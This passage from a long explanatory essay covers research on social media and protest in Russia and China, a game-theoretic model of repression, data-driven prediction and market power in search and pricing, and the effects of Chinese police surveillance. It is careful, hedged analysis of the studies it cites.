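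A later correction undermined the main result. In an *Online Corrigendum*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) reported that they had used wrong coordinates for 58 cities, which distorted two control variables, each city's distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the right distances, Durov's fellow students hardly predicted VK use. The F-statistic, which measures how well an instrument predicts the variable it stands in for, fell from 10.97 to 0.70. Researchers usually want at least 10, and an estimate based on an instrument this weak is almost uninformative.

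Enikolopov and colleagues blame the close correlation between the two corrected distances, which makes their effects hard to separate. When they used driving distances instead, the F-statistic rose to 14.4, and the estimates became 4.3 percentage points for the chance of a protest and 18 percent for the number of protesters.

The economists chose driving distance after the original method had failed, though it is a reasonable choice because students probably travelled by road. The corrected straight-line distances also predicted VK use strongly, and they imply that VK was more popular in cities closer to Saint Petersburg than to Moscow. These cities may have had other ties to Saint Petersburg that affected both who studied there and who joined VK. Even with the corrected distances, cities that had sent more of Durov's contemporaries to the university had more protests in 2011. VK is still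 the most likely explanation, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seemed in 2020. The correction also weakened the evidence that VK increased the pro-government vote.

The protests faded in 2012, after clashes with the police in Moscow led to charges against more than 30 activists. In a later chapter, *Social media and protest participation*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) caution that the 2011 protests had surprised the government, and that a government expecting protests could censor calls to assemble.

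### Mobile internet and approval of governments

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021) combined data on the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary use of social media, with surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017. On average, approval of the government fell as 3G spread. The drop occurred only in countries with an uncensored internet, and it was larger where the government censored newspapers and television.

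This happened partly because people learned about real corruption. After revelations such as the Panama Papers, leaked files about offshore companies, people in regions with 3G came to see their governments as more corrupt. In the few countries with the least corruption, 3G raised approval of the government. Guriev and colleagues also found that 3G caused ruling parties in Europe to lose votes, which went to populist parties rather than to the rest of the opposition.

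The results for 3G and VK differ but do not conflict, because people can learn something damaging about their rulers without protesting and can organize a protest without learning anything new. The absence of an effect in censored countries is hard to interpret. Censorship may have kept people from learning about corruption, or they may have learned about it and hidden their disapproval from the interviewer. If they hid it, the surveys would understate how much 3G changed people's private opinions.

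Another cross-country study, *Facebook Causes Protests* (2019), reports that Facebook had a larger effect on protest in countries where governments were either hardly or highly accountable. We would not expect this pattern if social media mainly threatened dictators.

### Why China allowed social media

In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* (2017), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu examined why China's government had not banned social media even though it might help people protest. They analysed about 13 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Millions of the posts discussed protests, and even more accused officials of corruption. The posts helped predict both where protests would occur and which officials would later face corruption charges.

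The central government therefore had a reason to tolerate complaints, because it learned things from them that local officials would rather hide. In the park example, the mayor's superiors could learn from the posts that residents opposed the sale, and the police could learn who was planning a march. Qin and colleagues found more protests and strikes where more people used Weibo, but they did not claim that Weibo caused them.

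### A model in which both sides have better tools

*Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which technology makes it easier both to organize opposition and to prevent it. The model focuses on how much effort each side makes, while the model by Gehlbach and colleagues focuses on what each side believes about the ruler's popularity.

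In a simple model, the government chooses a level of preventive repression, r, such as monitoring, censorship and early arrests. This is also the probability that it stops an opposition group before the group can mobilize anyone. The group chooses a level of organizing effort, p, which is also the probability that it brings the government down if it isn't stopped. The two sides choose at the same time, and holding power is worth 1 to each. The government falls with probability p(1 − r).

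Prevention costs the government r²/(2a), and organizing costs the opposition p²/(2b), so each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. Better technology raises a, b or both. Doubling a halves the cost of any given amount of prevention.

Each side adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it gains. A little more prevention gains the government p, because prevention matters only if the opposition would otherwise have won, and it costs r/a. The government therefore chooses r = ap. A little more organizing gains the opposition 1 − r and costs p/b, so the opposition chooses p = b(1 − r). Solving the two equations gives:

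r = ab/(1 + ab)

p = b/(1 + ab)

chance that the government falls = b/(1 + ab)²

The table uses invented values for illustration, since nobody has measured a and b for a real country. The government's payoff is its chance of survival minus what it spends on prevention.

| Technology | Prevention (r) | Organizing (p) | Chance the government falls | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
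| Both become cheaper: a = 1, b = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Only organizing becomes cheaper: a = 0.5, b = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Only prevention becomes cheaper: a = 1, b = 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.72 |

Prevention rises in all three cases. When prevention becomes easier, the government does more of it. When only organizing becomes easier, the government has no better tools, but it faces a more active opposition and so has more to gain from stopping it early. Dragu and Lupu prove that this holds for a wide range of cost functions, not just the ones used here.

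Better technology can raise or lower the chance that the government falls. It makes organizing easier, which encourages the opposition to do more, but it also leads the opposition to expect more repression, which discourages it. In the illustration, doubling both a and b lowers the chance of a fall from 32 to 25 percent. Starting from a more primitive technology, with a and b at 0.25, the same doubling would have raised it from 22 to 32 percent. In Dragu and Lupu's example, where one number represents technology on both sides, the chance of a fall peaks when that number is about 0.58.

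Making it easier for people to organize can even make a government less likely to fall. If a is 1 and b doubles from 1 to 2, prevention and organizing both rise to 0.67, and the chance of a fall drops from 25 to 22 percent. The government is still worse off, because the additional prevention takes resources, and its payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.56. Dragu and Lupu therefore expect rulers to block tools that only help people organize, such as a new messaging app like WhatsApp, and to welcome tools that only help the police, such as facial recognition.

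Preference prediction could change either a or b. Police software that predicts who is likely to organize would raise a, while a published estimate showing that most people want a new government could raise b by making recruitment easier. Laws that make surveillance more expensive would lower a. In the illustration, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 while b stays at 1 reduces prevention from 0.50 to 0.33 and raises the chance that the government falls from 25 to 44 percent.

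### Protests that never happened

The model also suggests that studying only opposition groups that managed to organize can be misleading. When both technologies improve in the illustration, the chance of winning for a group that the government fails to stop rises from 40 to 50 percent. A researcher who looked only at such groups would conclude that technology had weakened the government. But the share of groups that get that far falls from 80 to 50 percent, so the government becomes safer overall.

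This is a serious objection to drawing general lessons from the Arab Spring. It applies less to the studies of Africa and Russia, which also included places without protests. But those studies compared places within the same country, so they could not detect a response that a government made everywhere at once. If the Kremlin reacted to the protests of 2011 by watching every city more closely, a comparison of cities with many and few VK users would miss most of that reaction.

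Dragu and Lupu cite research finding that killings and torture by governments have declined in recent decades. They suggest that some governments may kill fewer protesters because they now stop more protests from forming, in which case the decline would partly reflect tighter control.

Dragu and Lupu, in *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?*, use Egypt as an example. Mubarak's government was not very good at digital surveillance. Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's government expanded it greatly, and Egypt has not had a protest movement comparable to the 2011 uprising since. But Egyptian security forces also killed hundreds of demonstrators in Cairo in August 2013, and those killings alone could explain the lack of a comparable movement. Elsewhere, mass protests helped bring down long-serving presidents in Algeria and Sudan in 2019. In Dragu and Lupu's model, digital technology can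 either raise or lower the chance that a government falls, so the model fits both outcomes and neither is a strong test of it.

The prediction that prevention will increase is easier to test. Dragu and Lupu cite reports by Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, which show growing restrictions on internet use. The reports fit the model, but governments might have added restrictions simply because more people were online.

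### One opposition group, choosing at the same time

Dragu and Lupu assume that each side acts without seeing what the other is doing. This is reasonable for secret surveillance, but governments often want people to know that the police are watching. In an appendix, they show that their results still hold if the government acts first and the opposition sees only imperfectly what the government did.

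If the opposition can see all of the government's prevention before it organizes, the government knows that each increase in prevention will discourage some organizing, so it chooses more, r = 2ab/(1 + 2ab). At the starting point, this lowers the government's chance of falling from 32 to 22 percent. Making organizing easier still raises that chance, to 25 percent, and making prevention easier still lowers it, to about 13 percent. The main conclusions therefore don't depend on the order of moves.

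The assumption that prevention discourages the opposition is more doubtful. Hager and Krakowski found that secret police officers provoked more protest in Polish towns, apparently because people were angry at being watched. If anger outweighs fear, p rises with r instead of falling, and more surveillance could make a government less safe. Rulers would then have a reason to keep surveillance secret, even though visible surveillance works better in the model.

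Dragu and Lupu, like Gehlbach and colleagues, treat the opposition as a single player. The VK threshold and the smaller protests where users were split between two networks suggest that the number of people on a shared network matters. But in Dragu and Lupu's model, making organizing easier always changes effort smoothly.

A divided opposition also gives the police more ways to stop a protest. In the ten-person example, only A is willing to protest alone. If the police detain A the night before, B stays home because nobody else is protesting, and so does everyone else. The same happens after C becomes easier to recruit, even though nine people would otherwise have marched. Detaining H or I instead would hardly matter. A government that could identify A would therefore need very little force. In the model, however, a government can improve prevention only by spending more or by paying less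 for the same amount.

As in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, the government cannot make concessions. If a real government responds to complaints on Weibo by dismissing a corrupt official, fewer people may want to protest, and a researcher counting protests could not easily tell whether people were satisfied or afraid.

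## Prediction from digital traces and the power of large firms, 2012 to 2026

Companies also wanted to predict what people would do next, and they had many records of their customers' behavior. These records, which researchers call digital traces, include searches, clicks, purchases and locations, and people usually leave them while doing something else. In February 2012 the *New York Times* described how the retailer Target estimated which customers were pregnant from their purchases of about 25 products, such as unscented lotion, so that it could send them coupons before its competitors did.

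### What likes were supposed to reveal

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, used the Facebook profiles of 58,466 American volunteers, who had an average of 170 "likes" each. The researchers made a table with a row for each person and a column for each liked page, then compressed it to 100 columns that captured which pages tended to attract the same people. They fitted a regression to predict each trait from these columns and tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it.

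Given one Democrat and one Republican, the program could tell which was which 85 percent of the time. For gay and straight men, the figure was 88 percent, although fewer than 5 percent of the gay users had links to explicitly gay groups. Choosing between two people when one of them certainly has the trait is much easier than judging a single stranger. The program did worse at predicting test scores, with correlations of 0.39 for intelligence and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

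In 2015, Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell reported that a program given 300 of a person's Facebook likes could judge their personality better than their spouse could. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, told clients it could profile and target voters by personality, and it obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. When newspapers exposed this in 2018, many people concluded that a company could read voters' minds and change their votes. Britain's data protection regulator later found that the firm had mostly used standard methods, and that its own staff worried that its marketing overstated its work.

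Researchers had meanwhile tested how well extensive data about a person predicts their future. For the Fragile Families Challenge, the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family would lose its home. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the best entries explained about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent for the other four outcomes. A simple regression on four variables did almost as well. These results count against the belief that enough data makes a person's life predictable. They do not contradict Kosinski's results, because the teams used surveys instead of likes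 and predicted outcomes six years ahead.

Experiments with political advertising also suggested that targeting has limited power. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) tested 49 campaign advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 randomized experiments. On average an advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect varied little between kinds of viewer, which leaves little to gain from targeting. In the 2020 election, a group opposed to Trump spent $8.9 million on eight months of social media advertising aimed at two million persuadable voters in five battleground states. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) found that the campaign had no effect on average turnout, although turnout rose by 0.4 points among people whom a model had classed as leaning toward Joe Biden. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit from targeting in a survey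 experiment. On one of two policy issues, choosing the message to fit the viewer beat the alternatives by 70 percent or more, but using more than one fact about the viewer added nothing.

Gains this small matter more in business than in politics, because a retailer can earn them on every sale while a campaign has one election. Whether the profit gives a firm power depends on whether rivals can make equally good predictions and customers can go elsewhere.

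### Does more data keep improving the product?

A firm with more customers collects more data, which may improve its product and bring in more customers. Economists call this improvement "returns to data". If the returns never level off, a rival that starts with few customers cannot catch up.

The gains from more data level off in many cases. Patrick Bajari and colleagues (2019) found that Amazon's forecasts of a product's weekly sales improved as the product's sales history grew longer, though by less and less, while adding data on more products hardly helped. This weakens the claim that a large retailer's records make it unbeatable at predicting demand for a new product.

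Web search is the best-studied case and is more favourable to large firms, because so many searches are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large search engine receives nine times as many queries as a small one. For each query, both engines compare two pages and put the one that more of their past users preferred on top. Sixty percent of users would prefer page A. For a popular query, the large engine has 90,000 past searches and the small one has 10,000, so both choose A almost every time. For a rare query, the large engine has 90 past searches and puts the wrong page on top about 3 percent of the time, while the small one has 10 and does so about 27 percent of the time.

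Tobias Klein, Madina Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues found this pattern in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2022). A small search engine's results were about as good as Google's for popular searches but worse for rare ones. When the researchers kept its algorithm fixed and varied only how much data it had, quality changed as the explanation predicts. Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker had earlier found little evidence that storing users' past searches for less time made search engines less accurate, but old searches may matter less than the number of people searching now.

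Data does not explain all of Google's lead. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment with American desktop users. Making Google users actively choose a search engine raised the share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points. But when the researchers paid Google users to try Bing for two weeks, a third wanted to keep it. Many had apparently underestimated Bing, a mistake that better data at Microsoft would not correct.

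### Orders to share Google's data

Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. He found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined. Fortune (2025) reported that his September 2025 remedies decision requires Google to give "qualified competitors" some of its search index and records of how users interact with results, but no advertising data, and that a technical committee will help enforce the order for six years. Mehta also barred exclusive distribution contracts but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

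Judge Mehta entered the final judgment in the Google search case on 5 December 2025, and both sides appealed. Google asked him to suspend the data sharing during the appeal. He refused in May 2026, mainly because the sharing was "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026), but he left Google free to ask again. The Justice Department wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Allcott's experiment partly supports this request, because many participants did not switch back after the researchers changed their default to Bing.

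The appeals court had not yet scheduled a hearing when the government filed its final brief on 21 October 2026. Both sides had jointly asked for one as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The two sides were still disputing in the trial court what the order requires, so there is no evidence yet on whether shared data would help a rival.

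The European Union's formal rules go further. Its Digital Markets Act obliged Google to share search data, but Google's first offer removed 90 to 100 percent of unique queries and excluded AI chatbots, according to the trade site PPC Land. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a decision that makes chatbots with search functions eligible to receive the data. The decision takes effect in January 2027 and requires Google to share, in anonymized form, the same data it uses to improve its own search.

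Rare queries are the data a small rival needs most and the hardest to anonymize. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches under numbers instead of names, and reporters soon identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. Google challenged the Commission's decision in court in September 2026, saying it would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz 2026, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*). Google has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the problem is real, because removing every query that might identify someone would also remove most of the data the rival lacks.

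### One seller, three buyers

A firm can also use predictions to decide how much to charge each customer. Suppose three buyers value a product at $10, $6 and $3, each wants one, and the product costs nothing to make. A seller that sets a single price earns the most by charging $6, which brings in $12, compared with $10 at a price of $10 and $9 at a price of $3. The first buyer gains $4, the second breaks even, and the third doesn't buy.

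A monopolist that knows all three values charges $10, $6 and $3. It earns $19, and the buyers get no surplus. The table also shows two sellers that know less.

| What the seller knows | Prices | Seller earns | Buyers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individuals | 6 for everyone | $12 | $4 |
| Only who values it at 3 | 6, 6 and 3 | $15 | $4 |
| Only who values it at 10 | 10, 6 and 6 | $16 | $0 |
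| All three values | 10, 6 and 3 | $19 | $0 |
| Two rivals that both know all three values and sell the same product | 0 for everyone | $0 | $19 |

If the seller knows who can pay least, nobody here is worse off, as with a student discount. If it knows who can pay most, the buyers lose $4. (The seller in that row would earn just as much by charging the other two $3 each, and the buyers would then gain $3.) If the seller mistakes the buyer who values the product at $6 for another who values it at $10, it loses that sale but still earns $13, more than with one price. All of this works only if the buyers cannot resell to one another, since otherwise the buyer who pays $3 could supply the rest.

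*Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra, reports a test of personalized pricing at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. New business customers answered a few questions when they registered, such as which state they were in and what kind of job they had to fill. ZipRecruiter normally charged $99 a month. The researchers randomly quoted prices from $19 to $399, used machine learning to estimate how each type of customer responded, and then tested the resulting prices on new customers.

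Replacing ZipRecruiter's $99 price with a better single price raised expected profit by 55 percent, and personalizing the price added another 19 percent. The larger gain therefore required no predictions about individuals. Compared with the best single price, personalized pricing left customers as a group worse off, though more than 60 percent of them paid less. In simulations, Dubé and Misra found that customers did not become steadily worse off as the seller's data became more detailed.

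Nicholas Buchholz and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a study of a ride-hailing platform in Prague. They estimated that personalized prices would lower passengers' benefit by 2.5 percent and raise the total benefit to everyone, including drivers and the platform, by 5.2 percent.

### Rivals that can also predict

When two rivals in the example both know all three values, each undercuts the other for every buyer until the price reaches cost. They would do this without predictions too, because their products are identical. Prediction changes competition when customers have a reason to prefer one seller.

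Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives analysed this case in 1988. For example, two hairdressers might work at opposite ends of a town, with 100 customers spread evenly between them. Everybody wants one haircut, and crossing the whole town costs a customer $8 in time and trouble. If each hairdresser charges every customer the same price, that price is $8 above cost and each makes a profit of $400.

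Now suppose one of them learns where every customer lives and, after seeing the other's posted price, quotes each customer an individual price. She earns $450 and her rival $100. She attracts distant customers with low prices and charges nearby ones up to $12, so the 25 customers nearest to her pay more than before. If both set individual prices, they compete for every customer, and each earns $200. Nobody pays more than the original $8, and the average price is $4.

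Each hairdresser earns more by personalizing prices, whatever the other does, but when both do it, their profits fall by half. This result from Thisse and Vives is the main theoretical reason to think that prediction can weaken firms when all of them have it. The danger to customers is greater when only one firm has it. Andrew Rhodes and Jidong Zhou (2024) found that customers can be worse off when only some firms in a market can personalize prices than when all or none can.

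Even with several sellers, a firm might predict which customers will not look elsewhere. With a single posted price, shoppers who compare prices protect those who don't, because the seller cannot tell them apart. If it can, it offers a good price only to those who compare. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026), George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that shoppers lose the advantage of being "essentially anonymous when the price is set".

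### What regulators have found and required

American regulators have found less personalized pricing than the public suspects, partly because it is hard to detect. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information from companies that sell pricing tools to other firms. In January 2025 its staff reported that these companies had at least 250 clients and could use data such as location and mouse movements to set prices. A critic quoted by the IAPP, a professional association, complained that the FTC had published hypothetical examples instead of "robust factual findings".

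The suggestive cases are also ambiguous. *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026) reports that the city council cited an investigation that found price differences of up to 23 percent between customers of a grocery delivery platform. Those differences came from pricing experiments, which can assign prices at random without using customer data. A whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company also told the council that the company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

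The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) conceded that nobody understands well how common personalized pricing is or how it affects consumers. Congress has not given the agency power to ban it. The FTC proposes instead to treat undisclosed personalized pricing as probably unfair or deceptive wherever people reasonably expect one price for all. A shop would have to tell customers that a price is personalized, on what basis, and from what kinds of data. Telling a customer only that her price is "specially selected" would not be enough.

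The FTC's examples include a ride-hailing company that charges a passenger more because it can see that she has no competitor's app on her phone, and a hotel that charges a guest more because it infers that he is travelling to a funeral. Both firms would be predicting which customers are unable to refuse a higher price.

On 28 October 2026 the FTC ordered nine companies, including Delta, Uber, Instacart and Walmart, to explain how they set prices within 45 days of receiving the order. Delta replied that it has never used or tested individualized offers based on personal data, and Walmart's chief executive had already said that the company does not use shopping history or willingness to pay (Durbin 2026, *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal*). The FTC is also asking whether ride and delivery companies use drivers' histories to set their pay. A company that knew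 the least each driver would accept could pay only that, just as the monopolist charges each buyer the most she will pay.

Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey have bans, and Seattle passed one in October 2026. The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 on 12 November for a ban with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The mayor had not signed it by 14 November, and it would take effect a year after becoming law. The city would still allow loyalty programmes based on past purchases, and discounts for groups such as veterans and teachers. Customers would have to tell the shop that they belong to such a group, because the shop would not be allowed to infer it. They could also ask which of their data the shop used to set a price.

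Businesses object that much personalization lowers prices. It does lower the price for the buyer who values the product at $3, and she would go without it if a ban stopped the seller from identifying her. But the buyers as a group would still keep $4 under a ban and nothing under full prediction. Disclosure alone would not change the monopolist's prices in the example, because buyers who learn how it sets them have no other seller to go to. Disclosure would have more effect in the hairdressers' town, where an offended customer can go to another hairdresser.

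### Other people's data

Other people's data may reveal a person's preferences even if she keeps her own data private. Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar (2022) modeled this problem in *Too Much Data*.

Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, have tastes that correlate at 0.8, so knowing one friend's tastes removes 0.8², or 64 percent, of the uncertainty about the other's. A platform gains $10 from knowing a person's tastes completely, and each friend values complete privacy at $12. If only privacy and the platform's gain matter, neither should sell their data.

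But the platform can pay Ana $12, which just compensates her. It gains $10 from knowing Ana and $6.40 from what her data reveal about Ben, so it makes a profit of $4.40 after paying her. Ben has lost 64 percent of his privacy, worth $7.68 to him, without being asked or paid. His remaining privacy is worth $4.32 to him, so he would now sell his own data for that much.

If each friend expects the other to sell, both accept $4.32. The platform earns $11.36, and Ana and Ben each end up $7.68 worse off than if neither had sold. Someone who saw only the price might conclude that they hardly care about privacy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve this problem and may make it worse. They suggest that an intermediary could remove from the data whatever reveals information about people who have not agreed to share.

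The result depends on how similar people are. At a correlation of 0.2, Ana's data would reveal only 4 percent of the information about Ben. But platforms have data on many of Ben's acquaintances, and the small amounts add up. James Bagrow, Xipei Liu and Lewis Mitchell (2019) estimated that the posts of eight or nine of a Twitter user's contacts contained about as much information for predicting the user's writing as the user's own past posts. Their estimate is an upper limit on how well any program could predict, and the next word in a post is little help in predicting how much someone will pay for a flight. The model also assumes that being predicted is harmful. If Ana and Ben valued their privacy at $2 each, selling their data would be efficient, and the only objection would be that the platform gets most of the gain.

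Kosinski's study worked the same way. It used data from a few people who stated their sexual orientation on Facebook to guess the orientation of others who had not.

### Cheap prediction and new entrants

Some economists think these dangers are exaggerated because prediction has become cheap. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argue in *Prediction Machines* (2018) that AI's main economic effect is to lower the cost of prediction. A small shop with no data scientists can rent demand forecasts, fraud detection and now a language model from a software company. The pricing firms that the FTC investigated serve hundreds of businesses, so they could in principle bring about the competition that Thisse and Vives described, in which every firm predicts and customers gain.

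A shared supplier of predictions can also weaken competition. The American company RealPage recommended rents to competing landlords using private data they had all supplied. The Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that it helped them avoid competing, and in November 2025 RealPage agreed to a settlement that limits its use of such data. Each landlord could get good predictions cheaply, but a tenant who moved from one landlord to another might face a rent recommended by the same program.

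History offers better evidence for the optimists. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker (2015) pointed to companies such as Airbnb, Uber and Tinder, which entered markets where established firms already had far more customer data. Google overtook older search engines that had more users, and Facebook overtook MySpace. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the FTC's monopoly case against Facebook's owner, Meta, in large part because TikTok had become a serious competitor. Google makes the same argument about search, complaining that Mehta's ruling ignored competition from "well-funded start-ups", according to AFP's *Google files to appeal decision in search monopoly case* (2026). Mehta did consider AI when choosing remedies, and the speed of change was one of his reasons for not breaking up the company.

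ChatGPT is the best recent example, since OpenAI built it without a search engine's click records. According to PPC Land, the European Commission replies that such chatbots may have innovative language models, but that Google's own chatbots are better at finding things on the web because they draw on its search data. Both points can be true, because a conversation depends less on other people's clicks than a search for an obscure repair manual does. EU rules on competition in digital markets have so far led about six million users to move to the Firefox browser, while Google has kept roughly 90 percent of searches.

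When a new company overtakes an incumbent, customers do not necessarily regain power. People could choose to leave MySpace for Facebook, but Facebook then built up records on billions of people. It also bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, two of the start-ups that might have replaced it.

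## What digital surveillance did in China and other autocracies, 2001 to 2026

Police forces collect digital traces too, and unlike retailers they can arrest the people they identify. Dragu and Lupu's model predicts that governments will do more of this as the tools improve. Most of the evidence on the effects of surveillance comes from China, which introduced its main systems in some counties years earlier than in others and whose agencies publish budgets and purchase contracts.

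### Why better information might cost citizens a clinic

In 2020 the political scientist Xu Xu argued in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that rulers lack information about individuals as well as about the general mood. A ruler may know that many people in a region are unhappy, but not which of them would organize a protest. Xu calls the likely organizers radicals and the other unhappy people moderates, and assumes that a large protest needs both.

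A ruler who cannot tell radicals from moderates has few good options. Mass arrests tend to provoke protest, hurt the economy and divide the ruling elite. Paying radicals to keep quiet is expensive, either side can break the bargain later, and neighbours who received nothing may start protesting too. So the ruler usually tries to co-opt people with services everyone can use, such as clinics and schools. These keep moderates from joining the radicals but don't win over the radicals themselves.

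Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has 1,000 unhappy residents, 20 of them radicals. A clinic that would satisfy the other 980 costs as much as 100 detentions. Without any information, the police would have to detain all 1,000 to be sure of catching the 20, so the county builds the clinic. Now suppose software gives the police a list that includes all the radicals. If one in five people on the list is a radical, the list has 100 names, and detaining them costs as much as the clinic. If half are radicals, the list has 40 names, and the county saves money by detaining them instead of building the clinic. The residents lose the clinic, and 20 of the 40 detainees had no intention of organizing anything.

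The mayor in the park example might drop the sale after learning that residents oppose it. Xu expects rulers who can identify individuals to lean toward arresting opponents rather than giving in to them. If officials used surveillance mainly to learn what people wanted, welfare spending should rise in places where unrest seemed likely. If they used it mainly to find people to arrest, police spending should rise and welfare spending should lag behind.

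### The Golden Shield Project

China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project in 1998, and the central government approved it in 2001. By 2005 the first phase had given local police databases of residents and of people who might threaten stability, along with ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. Software searched websites and forums for keywords and reported signs of trouble. An official in Sichuan told Xu that when a blacklisted petitioner, someone who takes complaints to higher authorities, booked a ticket to the provincial capital or Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras, which later gained facial recognition.

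Xu used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in places that got a system with the change over the same years in places that did not. For example, if security spending grew by 40 percent in the first group and 28 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the system would be 12 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

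In 2006 the ministry gave awards to about 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, for their work on the first phase. Xu assumed that these had finished by 2005 and that the other 280 finished later. Afterwards, counties in the 40 prefectures increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 11.6 percent more than the others did. That figure excludes the cost of the Golden Shield itself, which the central government mostly paid. A more cautious estimate, which accounts for each county's spending the year before, is 3.6 percent. Xu treats these as upper and lower limits.

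Even the lower figure is uncertain. The spending data end in 2007, and most of the gap opened in that last year. Police forces that won ministry awards may also have been growing faster for reasons unrelated to their databases.

The evidence on arrests is better. For the second phase, the ministry chose about 660 pilot counties across all the provinces to demonstrate the cameras to the rest of the country. Past political arrests did not predict which counties it chose. Xu counted 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017 in a database kept by a commission of the US Congress. After a pilot county's cameras were working, it made 0.095 more political detentions a year than other counties. The average for all counties was 0.13, so Xu describes detentions as almost doubling.

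This amounts to about one more recorded political prisoner per county every ten years. The true number is probably higher, because the database includes only detentions that human rights groups hear about. The result remains when Xu leaves out the most heavily policed places, Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing.

Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in counties with finished first-phase systems. Together with a small and uncertain shortfall in education, the lost growth was about 60 percent larger than the additional security spending, so that spending cannot account for all of it. In the second phase, pilot counties had 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds and harvested 4.7 percent less grain than they otherwise would have, but the numbers of welfare centres and school pupils did not clearly change. Grain is also an odd measure of co-optation, because pilot counties may have been turning farmland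 into city faster. Xu's study is therefore stronger evidence that surveillance increased repression than that it reduced benefits.

### Facial recognition and unrest

Beraja and colleagues studied facial recognition, a later surveillance tool. They searched almost three million Chinese government purchase contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial recognition firms. They compared these purchases with 9,267 protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports.

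Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by an increase of 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Another event, such as a factory closure, might have caused both, so Beraja and colleagues used weather as an instrumental variable. When discontent is high across the country, local conditions such as thunder or poor visibility partly determine whether a crowd gathers in a particular city. A statistical program chose the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. The estimates then rose to about 0.35 to 0.38, but they depend somewhat on how the program randomly splits the data. The median estimate over 100 splits was 0.24.

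Measuring whether the technology worked was harder. The police bought most of it where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead compared how much weather favourable to unrest raised it in prefectures where the police already had different amounts of the technology. In a prefecture with an average amount, an increase of one standard deviation in favourable weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more of the technology, the same increase raised unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about a quarter less.

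Where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about half. Cameras alone had no measurable effect, which suggests that identifying people matters more than filming them. Facial recognition bought by public hospitals, banks and schools had no clear effect either, so the result does not merely reflect modern, well-run city governments.

However, the police purchases were not random, so a city that bought more may also have tightened control in other ways. The result held when Beraja and colleagues accounted for police hiring. The main estimate is also imprecise, and its margin of error only just excludes zero by a lenient standard. The data come from news reports, so some of the decline could reflect less reporting, although counts from Radio Free Asia, which Chinese censors do not control, were similar.

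A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small step toward the kind of government Amodei fears, one that needs fewer people to carry out its orders.

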